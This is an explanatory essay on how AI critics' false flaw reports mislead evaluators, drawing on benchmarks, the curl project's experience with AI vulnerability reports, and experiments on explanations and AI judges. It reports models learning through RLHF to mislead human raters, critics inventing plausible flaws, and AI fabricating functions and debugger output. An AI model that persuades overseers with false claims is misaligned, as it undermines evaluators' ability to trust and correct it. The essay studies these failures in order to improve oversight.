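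Better models probably explain some of the difference between 6.1% and 83.2%, and differences in the papers and the kinds of mistake explain some more, but much of it may come from the scoring. SPOT's scoring counts a correct report as false when nobody has listed the error. Bianchi and colleagues had people decide whether each report was right, so a false report that convinced them would have counted as correct. The same applies to the scientists in the peer-review study, although it is less likely because they were experts with time to check. In both studies, "precision" is therefore the share of reports that careful evaluators accepted.

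Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge applies the scientists' criteria. It gives GPT-5.2 a precision of 88.9%, but the scientists judged only 60.0% of its criticisms to be correct, highly significant and well evidenced. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the figures are much closer, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The judge therefore seems to overrate some critics more than others, although the two evaluations covered slightly different sets of papers. This makes the newer GPT-5.4's score of 93.8% hard to interpret. The benchmark also suggests that a critic can sometimes find more flaws without a larger share of its criticisms being wrong. When GPT-5.4 could make 15 criticisms instead of five, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its precision did not fall.

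Later results on SPOT don't include precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewing system on 29 SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and the full system, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because the subset excludes errors in figures and the grader accepted any logically equivalent description of the error.

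That matters, the researchers explain, because if each run of a model raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error, ten runs leave a person with about 100 issues to check for one important find. Their system is meant to avoid this by removing duplicates and checking claims against web searches, but they report that it still sometimes wrongly calls a proof incorrect.

They also surveyed authors who had received its feedback before submitting to two conferences, STOC for theoretical computer science and ICML for machine learning.

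| | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC authors and 26% of the ICML authors found the feedback helpful but did not find it mostly factual. They may have been right to find it helpful, because catching one real error in a proof can justify an hour spent dismissing false ones. Jayaram and colleagues quote an author whose paper had a bug the team had missed for months. But authors know their own work well, and the same feedback could be less helpful to an evaluator who can't tell which parts to dismiss.

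Benchmarks with planted errors also leave false positives unmeasured. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and states that the benchmark doesn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught the most errors, 71, and raised 512 issues. The system that caught the fewest, 30, raised 125. Systems that caught more errors generally raised more issues, and since the original papers had flaws of their own, nobody knows how many of the extra issues were real. Biswas and colleagues also report only recall on their planted-error benchmark, where their system found 64% of the errors and a single prompt found 43%. A developer who chose a critic by such scores alone would have no reason to avoid one that reports many false flaws to evaluators.

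### Rewarding a critic for agreement

Developers could train a critic by rewarding it whenever an evaluator accepts its critique. This would reward accuracy if evaluators could always tell real flaws from false ones, but when they can't, it also rewards false critiques that convince them.

Suppose a piece of code is sound, and any false critique of it has a 20% chance of convincing an evaluator. If the critic writes eight and their chances of success are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

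$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^8 \approx 0.83$$

Each false critique usually fails to convince, but a search over eight of them will find a convincing one 83% of the time. Training can then make convincing false critiques more common.

Suppose half of the false critiques are plainly worded and convince evaluators 10% of the time, while the other half are full of technical terms and convince them 30% of the time. Overall, 20% succeed, and 75% of those are technical. If the next version of the critic writes the two styles in that proportion, 25% of its false critiques will succeed. After another round, 90% will be technical and 28% will succeed, even though the evaluators haven't changed and the critic is no more accurate.

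The 83% figure depends heavily on assuming independence. If one evaluator in five believes every critique and the others know the code well enough to reject them all, writing eight critiques leaves the figure at 20%. Real evaluators probably fall between these extremes.

Critics are also rewarded for reporting real flaws. If evaluators accept 60% of real flaws and 20% of false ones, a critic gets three times as much reward on average for reporting a real one, so training should push it towards accuracy wherever it can find real flaws. The problem is worst when the work is sound or its flaws are too hard for the critic to find, because a false critique is then the only way to get the reward.

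A penalty for rejected critiques gives the critic a reason to say nothing. Let an accepted critique earn 1 point, a rejected one lose *k* points, and silence earn 0. If evaluators accept a critique with probability *a*, reporting it pays on average only when

$$a > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

With the penalty *k* set to 1, the critic maximizes its reward by reporting only flaws that evaluators will accept more than half the time. It then leaves out false flaws that have a 20% chance of being accepted, but also a real flaw that is hard to explain and has a 40% chance. Reporting a false flaw that convinces 60% of evaluators still earns a positive reward on average. The penalty makes the critic select more strictly for persuasiveness, which is useful only to the extent that evaluators judge correctly.

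### Planted bugs as an anchor

McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on contractors' rankings of critiques. They told the contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, so critics were not rewarded simply for agreement. They also had contractors plant subtle bugs in most of the code and describe them, so that the people ranking the critiques knew about at least one real flaw. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on automated tests.

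An evaluator who knows where a bug was planted can reliably reward a critique that finds it. She has to judge the critique's other comments herself, and a false one that convinces her can still improve the critique's ranking. Including bug-free code in the training would give a clearer signal, since every bug reported there would be false, but only if someone had thoroughly checked that the code had no bugs.

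According to the contractors who rated it, CriticGPT hallucinated fewer bugs than ChatGPT, so training on human rankings doesn't necessarily produce a critic that invents more. But contractors from the same pool also supplied the training rankings. If training had taught CriticGPT to invent bugs that these contractors couldn't recognise as fake, their ratings would also have shown fewer hallucinations. McAleese and colleagues don't report an independent check that could show whether CriticGPT invented fewer bugs or just more convincing ones, though they do warn that critics may introduce new biases into people's labels.

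### Evidence from models that write answers

Experiments have found this kind of effect in models that write answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. The developers had not told the models to mislead anyone, but after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing people that they were right and no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

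Extending this result to critics is a plausible inference, because their reward also depends on the judgement of people who have limited time and can't fully check the work. But unlike a model that has to answer a question, a critic can decline to report anything. A critique that points to a particular line also shows the evaluator where to look, which could make false flaws easier to catch than false answers.

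None of the experiments described here trained a critic on evaluators' verdicts and then measured how many of its false flaws they accepted, so the matter remains unsettled. Such a test would need programs whose bugs researchers had established independently, including some with no bugs. Researchers would train two critics from the same model, one on evaluators' verdicts and the other on the established facts. If new evaluators accepted the first critic's false flaws more often after training, but not its real ones, training would have made it more persuasive without making it more useful.

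## How a false flaw comes to seem confirmed

An evaluator who distrusts a critic's explanation can run the code herself, which exposes many false flaws but not all. A critic may describe a failure that is easy to reproduce in a test but can never occur in the program itself, and the evaluator's test will then seem to confirm the flaw.

### A crash that cannot happen

Suppose a shop's program prints each customer's average spending per purchase. One of its functions adds up a list of numbers and divides the total by the list's length. The function divides by zero and fails if the list is empty. But the program creates a customer's list only when it reads that customer's first purchase, and it adds the purchase immediately, so it never passes the function an empty list.

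A critic reports that the program crashes when a customer has bought nothing. The evaluator runs the function on an empty list, gets the error the critic predicted, and accepts the flaw as real. Her test shows that the function fails on an empty list, but not that the program ever passes it one.

The critic was wrong to say that this program crashes, but it would have been right to say that the function doesn't handle empty lists. The crash would be real if the function belonged to a published library, whose users could pass it anything. Even in this program, a cautious programmer might add a check in case someone later changes the rest of the code.

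The critic could word its report in at least four ways.

| Version | Critique | Where the false premise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The program crashes on customers with no purchases. | "customers with no purchases" |
| Fluent | Some customers haven't bought anything yet. When the program gets to one of them, it crashes instead of printing an average. | "When the program gets to one of them" |
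| With jargon | The averaging routine is a partial function, so a zero-cardinality purchase list raises an unhandled ZeroDivisionError at runtime. | "a zero-cardinality purchase list" |
| Step by step | A customer has no purchases, so the program builds an empty list. It passes the list to the averaging function. The total is 0 and so is the length. Dividing 0 by 0 raises an error. Nothing catches the error, so the program stops. | the first two sentences |

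All four versions assume the program can produce an empty list. The experiments on fluency, jargon and mechanism suggest readers would find some more convincing than others, though nobody has tested these versions. The step-by-step version may be the hardest to doubt, because everything after its second sentence correctly describes what would happen to an empty list.

Running the function gives the same result whichever version the evaluator has read, so even someone unmoved by good prose can accept the flaw.

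Her test still helps. Suppose that of 100 such reports, 50 describe real crashes, 30 describe functions that fail only on input the program never produces, and 20 describe functions that work. Running the functions rules out the last 20. Of the remaining 80, 50 are real, so a report that passes the test has a 62.5% chance of being right, up from 50%. An evaluator who takes the test as proof will wrongly accept the 30 reports of unreachable crashes. Asking a colleague to repeat the test won't help, because he will get the same error.

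### Four steps to a wrong verdict

The evaluator's mistake can be broken into four steps, some better supported by evidence than others. In the table, "adopted framing" means accepting someone else's way of setting up a problem, including their idea of what would count as a test.

| Step | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The critique directs attention | She looks at the averaging function and not at the code that calls it | Measured for real flaws, which critiques helped people find in summaries; conjectured for false ones |
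| She adopts the critic's framing | She asks what an empty list does to the function, not whether one can occur | Measured in model judges, mostly with the framing of a model defending its answer; conjectured for people reading a critique |
| She checks what the critique offers for checking | She runs the function on an empty list | Measured in model judges of code; conjectured for people |
| She counts a passed check as proof of the whole claim | She concludes that the program crashes | Seen in individual transcripts of model judges; conjectured as a general habit |

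If the evaluator temporarily treats the critique as true to follow it, as Koehler's account suggests, she may never go back and check whether the list can be empty. But no experiment has followed people through all four steps with a false flaw.

### Model judges that stayed inside the framing

The best evidence on adopted framing comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In its experiments, one language model solved a problem and defended its answer. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from worked examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference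 in the other two.

Elasky and colleagues then had Claude Opus read transcripts and label how the judges had reached their verdicts. In 89–100% of the reviewed cases where judges had endorsed a wrong puzzle answer, it found that they had adopted the solver's framing, meaning they accepted the solver's rule and worked through the solver's examples without checking the rule against the new grid. On the programming tasks, it found that in 35–70% of the cases where judges had endorsed a wrong solution, depending on the pairing, they had run only the test cases that the solver or critic supplied.

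In one puzzle, a judge marked row after row as correct in an answer that had 165 wrong cells. It had checked only cells that the solver had pointed to. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the solver's pattern, but the judge never tested the pattern on that example.

These judges missed real flaws, whereas an evaluator who accepts a false flaw rejects good work. When the judges did reject correct answers, 67–100% of the reviewed cases were labelled "rationalisation", meaning the judge had built a plausible argument for the wrong verdict. Elasky and colleagues describe endorsing wrong answers as doing too little work and rejecting correct ones as doing the wrong work. It is therefore an inference that model judges would adopt a critic's framing as readily as a solver's.

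The two judges that gained nothing from a critic also checked less when one was present. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 61–67% and 25–53%. A single model assigned all these labels, and no person checked a sample of them, so large differences like these are more trustworthy than any one percentage.

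Two of the transcripts closely resemble the averaging example. In one, the judge rejected a correct program, claiming it would write to position −1 of a list. In Python, that would overwrite the last item and corrupt the data. But the line above allows the write only when the position isn't −1. The judge had invented this flaw itself and overruled both the solver and the critic.

In the other, a critic traced a correct program by hand but left out a line that reduces a counter. Its trace ended at −1 instead of the expected 3. After the solver pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the trace. A judge who reread only the trace could easily have missed the error, because the omitted line appears only in the program.

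### Critics that missed more than they invented

The main results of the same study are evidence against the idea that critics often mislead judges with false flaws. The table gives shares of all answers, except for the third column of figures, which is calculated from the published percentages.

| Stronger model / judge | Critic agreed with a wrong answer | Critic objected to a correct answer | Share of objections that were to correct answers | Judge rejected a correct answer, without and with a critic |
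|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 8.3% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.8%, 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 20.2% | 1.7% | 8% | 2.5%, 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 7.2% | 3.5% | 15% | 3.5%, 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 17.3% | 3.0% | 17% | 4.6%, 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 13.0% | 10.7% | 33% | 10.3%, 7.5% |

In every pairing, critics endorsed wrong work more often than they invented objections to correct work. Judges rejected slightly fewer correct answers with a critic than without one, when they should have rejected more if the critics' false objections had regularly seemed confirmed.

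Critics invented objections more often on code than on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a made-up rule is hard to fit to several worked examples, while a made-up trace of a program looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run it.

The instructions may have kept these numbers low, because the critic in the programming tasks was free to agree and lost if it objected to a solution that the judge found correct. A critic whose only job is to report flaws has less reason to hold back. The table also doesn't count false statements within objections to wrong answers. For example, one critic correctly noticed that a program failed on an input of 0, but said it printed 0 when it printed 4.

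Contest programs are also easier to check than the shop's program in one respect, because the problem statement specifies which inputs are allowed. In one task, a program had to build a tree from a given number of points so that the sizes of its branches added up to a given total. The critic argued that the program accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge tried three points and a total of 3, a test that neither of the other models had run, and the program built a tree with a total of 5. The problem allowed that input, so the result confirmed the flaw. Nobody has written down which lists the shop's averaging function can receive, so the evaluator has to work that out from the rest of the program.

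### Four people who read the same critique

A small study offers a hint about how people respond to such critiques. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique, without a score, of a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected. Four people with backgrounds in machine learning or AI security read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On this scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it.

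Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored the four people's judgements near the borderline. The two who never opened the paper gave it 5 and 6, and the two who did both gave it 5, so opening it made no visible difference to the scores.

Four ratings of one paper are very little evidence. Two of the four original reviewers had also given a borderline score. If half of all reviewers would give one without seeing any critique, all four new raters would do so by chance one time in 16 (0.5⁴). If 70% would, which fits the original scores nearly as well, all four would do so 24% of the time. Wang and colleagues had also chosen the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without the critique.

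The study had no comparison group that rated the paper without the critique, and nobody knows what the correct rating was. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. If that rating reflects the verdict the critique implied, the four people didn't simply adopt that verdict.

The study does illustrate a problem with relying on how many people agree. If four people independently give a paper similar scores, their agreement is some evidence about its quality. But if they have all read the same critique, they may agree because they adopted its framing. In the same way, several programmers could each run the averaging function on an empty list and conclude that the shop's program crashes.

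### The same evaluators with a better or worse critic

How much harm this does depends on how many of the critic's reports are real to begin with. Take the invented evaluators from the earlier illustration of signal detection, who accepted 80% of real flaws (*H*) and 60% of false ones (*F*) with explanations, and 60% and 37% without. If *p* is the share of reported flaws that are real, then the share of accepted flaws that are real is

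$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

The table applies this to 100 reports from a good critic and 100 from a poor one. Scientists who checked AI criticisms of published papers found a figure close to 84%.

| Reported flaws that are real | Explanations shown? | Real flaws accepted | False flaws accepted | Accepted flaws that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Yes | 67 | 10 | 87.5% |
| 84% | No | 50 | 6 | 89.5% |
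| 30% | Yes | 24 | 42 | 36% |
| 30% | No | 18 | 26 | 41% |

With the good critic, explanations lead evaluators to accept about 17 more real flaws and 4 more false ones, which most teams would consider a good trade. With the poor critic, evaluators accept 6 more real flaws and 16 more false ones. If accepting a false flaw does as much harm as accepting a real one does good, explanations help on balance only when 20*p* is greater than 23(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of reports that are real. This requires more than about 53% of the reports to be real.

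These evaluators can tell real flaws from false ones to some extent. But suppose they accept any crash they can reproduce, and all the false reports describe crashes like the one in the averaging function. They will accept every report, real or false. The share of accepted flaws that are real will be 84% with the good critic and 30% with the poor one, the same as if nobody had run a test.

### False vulnerability reports to curl

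Outside the laboratory, the maintainers of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, have spent years dealing with false reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, analyzed an early example in slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The AI had made up the supposedly faulty function, the crash and the debugger output offered as proof. The report seemed to contain all the necessary evidence, but a reader who searched curl's code for the function would not have found it.

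Even so, rejecting such reports took time. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

He classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop" and suspected AI use in others. Only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team had to spend 30 to 240 hours reading 20 reports to find one genuine vulnerability.

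Since May 2025, the project had required reporters to state whether they had used AI. In the announcement that Willison (2025) quotes, Stenberg promised follow-up questions for those who said yes and instant bans for anyone who submitted slop. According to LWN, reporters admitted to using AI in three or four cases and then stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

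The project also paid up to $10,000 for a critical vulnerability, and Stenberg thought this was why submitters called every vulnerability they reported critical. It ended the payments early in 2026. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours in the month before. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

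The people who submitted these reports had each received a critique from an AI, and had either accepted it or passed it on without caring whether it was true. The rewards gave them a reason not to care, but Stenberg thought many sincerely believed they were helping. The case doesn't show that false flaws fool experts, because the maintainers, who know their code well, rejected the reports.

By late 2026 the problem had changed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. AI now played some part in every vulnerability report the project received. The reports were far too long but usually accurate, and often came with a reproducer, which is code that triggers the problem. The AIs were still bad at distinguishing ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities, as human reporters had been.

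Maintainers' workload has not fallen as reports have improved. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. In July the project temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports, according to a press release from the security company AISLE (2026). In late October, about ten were arriving each day, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and the team decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public. According to his slides, each issue takes hours to days of work, and higher-quality reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to think about a real bug before deciding that no attacker could use it.

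In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers judged that five (11%) were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all and one was completely wrong.

The 36 ordinary bugs resemble the averaging example in that a reproducer can prove that the code misbehaves without proving that an attacker could exploit it. Stenberg says the problems AI finds tend to be theoretical ones that no user has ever run into. But he doesn't explain each verdict, and the project had recently tightened its criteria for a minor vulnerability, so some of the 36 may be failures that can occur in curl but do little harm.

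Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) were right that there was a bug, but only five were right that there was a vulnerability. If the invented evaluators had judged these reports with explanations, 93% of the bugs they accepted would have been real, but only 14% of the vulnerabilities. In its press release, AISLE reports a much better result, with 28 of its 29 findings valid. AISLE is describing its own product, though Stenberg also praises its findings in the release and mentions the skilled people who back them up.

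The one report that was completely wrong recommended replacing code that handled the issue correctly, and the change would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

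## What makes evaluators less easily persuaded by a wrong explanation

Asking readers to explain a phenomenon themselves roughly halved the appeal of jargon, and telling people the correct answers made them less willing to follow an assistant that was always wrong. Researchers have also tried changing what the AI shows people and when. Some of these changes help protect people from wrong answers, but they often make people take longer or reject advice that was right.

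### Showing evidence and leaving out the verdict

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim in a sentence, and gave a judgement with a confidence figure. The researchers could show or hide each part. They compared nine forms of assistance with none, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table covers the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Its judgement was right on 60.5% of them.

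| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. In the last two columns, a rater counts as accepting the AI's judgement whenever she reached the same verdict, even if she never saw the AI's. These figures are approximate because raters who said they couldn't assess a sentence counted as wrong.

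Showing raters the AI's reasoning alongside its judgement helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The reasoning mainly made raters more willing to accept the AI's judgements, so their response bias (c) shifted a lot while their ability to tell right judgements from wrong ones (d') changed little. Quoted evidence did improve that ability, which is consistent with the view that explanations are useful only when they let people verify an answer.

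Raters followed the AI's wrong judgements even though the display warned them in several places that the AI could be misleading. Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to the hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters did better with the bonus than without it (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still did significantly worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

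Evidence may have done no harm partly because it was often sound even when the judgement wasn't. The system checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. But a critic's accurate quotations can still mislead, as Claude Opus 4.5's did in its review of the air-quality paper.

The benefit of evidence is also less secure than the table suggests. Evidence raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), but a strict correction for comparing nine forms of assistance would require a p-value below 0.006. In a later round, raters had more practice and scored 74.1% on these sentences without help. Evidence did not significantly improve their accuracy, and the fullest display, with reasoning, judgement and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. People who evaluate critiques every day are probably more like these practised raters than the earlier ones, so for them the case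 for hiding the AI's verdict is stronger than the case for adding evidence.

Jain and colleagues also had the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and leave the rest to people. When people saw evidence, their majority votes brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Practised raters reached about 90% with or without evidence. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so these figures may be slightly too high.

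### Passages, explanations and two opposed arguments

The idea of withholding the verdict goes back at least to Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

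| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Showing people arguments for both sides protected them from wrong explanations, but they also did worse on the claims ChatGPT had right, so their ability to tell right explanations from wrong ones hardly changed. The second argument seems to have made people less willing to accept the first, whether or not it was correct. ChatGPT could write a convincing case for either side, and when it argued that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it invented the ranking.

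Showing raters two opposed arguments had even less effect in the study by Jain and colleagues. It didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. A better debate might have more effect, since the researchers hadn't trained their model to argue both sides, and raters may have ignored the display because it contained twice as much text as any other.

Reading the Wikipedia passages took 2.53 minutes per claim, while reading the explanation took 1.01. People who had both took about 2.7 minutes and were no more accurate than those who had only the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who never saw its explanation. This suggests that putting the evidence beside a wrong explanation doesn't cancel the explanation's effect, but the difference is uncertain because each percentage is based on about 70 judgements.

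People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their wrong explanations harder to spot.

How much effort checking takes seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A critic can lower that effort by supplying something the evaluator can run. In the /safedir example, it could give a path that gets past the check. For the shop's program, it should have to supply a file of purchases that crashes the whole program, not just an empty list for one function. No such file exists, so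 the critic would fail the test.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept advice. In the experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which recognised that ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

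When the AI had missed the right ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Across the other designs combined, which made people think, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so making people think recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

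Overall accuracy rose only from 56% to 57%. Since people did much better when the AI was wrong, these figures imply that they did about five points worse when it was right. The study found no difference among the designs, so it isn't evidence for deciding first in particular. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they trusted and liked most, which is a reason not to choose a design based on evaluators' preferences.

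A newer experiment more directly tests the effect of deciding first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to answer before seeing AI advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. For each classroom scenario, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a student who rarely volunteered in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, based on the inference that this student was disengaged.

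When the advice was misleading, trainees who had answered first had 1.91 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. Their odds of copying the advice completely were 0.40 times as high. When the advice was correct, their odds of a right answer were 0.82 times as high, a difference that chance could explain. But the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so answering first may have led them to reject a fair amount of good advice. Yan notes that the experiment wasn't designed to rule that out.

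Letting people choose when to consult the AI had a clearer downside. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, but when people had to ask for its opinion, they did so on only 26.5% of trials. Having to ask made them do worse when the AI was right, and they did not do significantly better when it was wrong.

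Interventions of this kind may not help professionals either. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence.

Having the evaluator decide first is also harder with a critic. She would have to review all of the work before reading the critique, and she might still have no opinion about the line the critic mentions. It would be easier to show her the claim and the line, ask her whether the flaw exists, and only then show her the explanation. None of these studies tried that. It would keep the explanation from shaping her first look at the code, but even the claim alone could lead her to the wrong test, as in the averaging example.

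### Turning a critique into a test

For some flaws, a statistical test can replace part of the evaluator's judgment. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic that uses such tests on statistical models. In the main example, a model predicts radon levels in houses from uranium alone and omits whether each measurement came from the basement or the first floor.

The critic, a language model, reads a description of the data and the code of the statistical model, but not the data themselves. It proposes a test statistic, which is a number that might reveal a problem, such as the difference in average radon between basements and first floors. It also writes a short program to calculate this number. The statistical model then generates *m* artificial data sets, which show what the data might look like if the model were right. The p-value is the share of these in which the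 statistic *T* is at least as large as in the real data:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of artificial data sets with } T \ge T_{\text{real}}}{m}$$

If 3 of 1,000 artificial data sets have a difference between floors at least as large as the one in the real data, *p* is 0.003. A small *p* means that the model would rarely produce such a large difference, so the critic has probably found a real discrepancy.

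A critic that proposes many statistics will sometimes find a small p-value by luck. With 24 independent statistics and a threshold of 5%, at least one would wrongly count against a sound model 71% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴). Li and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics. The p-value of 0.003 becomes 0.072, which is above the threshold, so the critic doesn't report the discrepancy. The critic's description of the discrepancy has no influence on this result, however persuasive it might be.

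In simulations where the statistical model was correct, CriticAL's false-positive rate closely followed the threshold the researchers had set. The tests were small, with 20 random copies of each pairing of model and data. In the radon example, CriticAL wrote 20 critiques and kept five, four of which identified the missing floor variable. An ordinary language-model critic made generic suggestions. When a second system used them to revise the model, it often added every available variable, including two unrelated to radon in the simulated data.

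The known error rate applies to the discrepancy, not to the explanation. Li and colleagues have a language model describe each significant result in words, and it could persuasively name the wrong cause of a real discrepancy. CriticAL's fifth critique was correct that the radon model got the range of radon levels wrong, but it didn't identify the missing variable as the reason. The correction for multiple tests also has to count every statistic the critic tried. A developer who ran the critic repeatedly and kept only the significant results would bring back the false positives.

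The method works for flaws where someone can generate the results expected without the flaw. Statistical models that can simulate data allow this, although Li and colleagues tested only Bayesian models, which express uncertainty about their parameters as probabilities. The same reasoning could apply to a claim that a change made a program slower. An evaluator could time both versions 20 times in random order, then repeatedly shuffle the version labels on the timings to see how often chance produces as large a difference.

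Other flaws can't be checked with a p-value. To confirm a reported crash, an evaluator needs a permitted input that causes it. Some objections, such as that a paper ignores earlier work or that a design will be hard to maintain, have no distribution of results to compare them with, so someone still has to judge them.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether the way a critique is written changes how often evaluators accept false flaws. Two experiments on AI advice come fairly close. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) showed each participant right and wrong answers in every combination of with or without an explanation and with or without sources. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions accompanied by explanations with predictions alone. Explanations made people rely on the AI more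 but didn't improve accuracy, and an exploratory analysis traced much of the added reliance to trials where the AI was wrong.

An experiment with critiques could match real and false flaws by using pairs of programs. Researchers would take a program with a known bug and fix the bug in a copy, so the same critique would be true of the original and false of the fixed copy. For example, they could show the /safedir comment with either the original function or the version that resolves links and includes the closing slash. Each evaluator would see only one version.

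Each critique would come in five versions, one with only the claim, for comparison, and four that add a plain, fluent, jargon-filled or mechanistic explanation. The four explanations should be about equally long, since length alone can impress readers, and people other than the evaluators should confirm beforehand that the fluent one is easier to read. The evaluators would be programmers who could run the code. They would accept or reject each critique and rate how satisfying it was. They would be paid for correct verdicts but get no feedback until the end.

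The table shows what different results would mean for fluent or jargon-filled critiques, compared with plain ones.

| Real flaws accepted | False flaws accepted | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| More | More, with d' unchanged | The wording makes evaluators lenient, which supports the worry |
| No change | More | The wording makes false flaws harder to spot, which supports it more strongly |
| No change | No change, though satisfaction rises | Evaluators like the wording but don't act on it, which counts against the worry |
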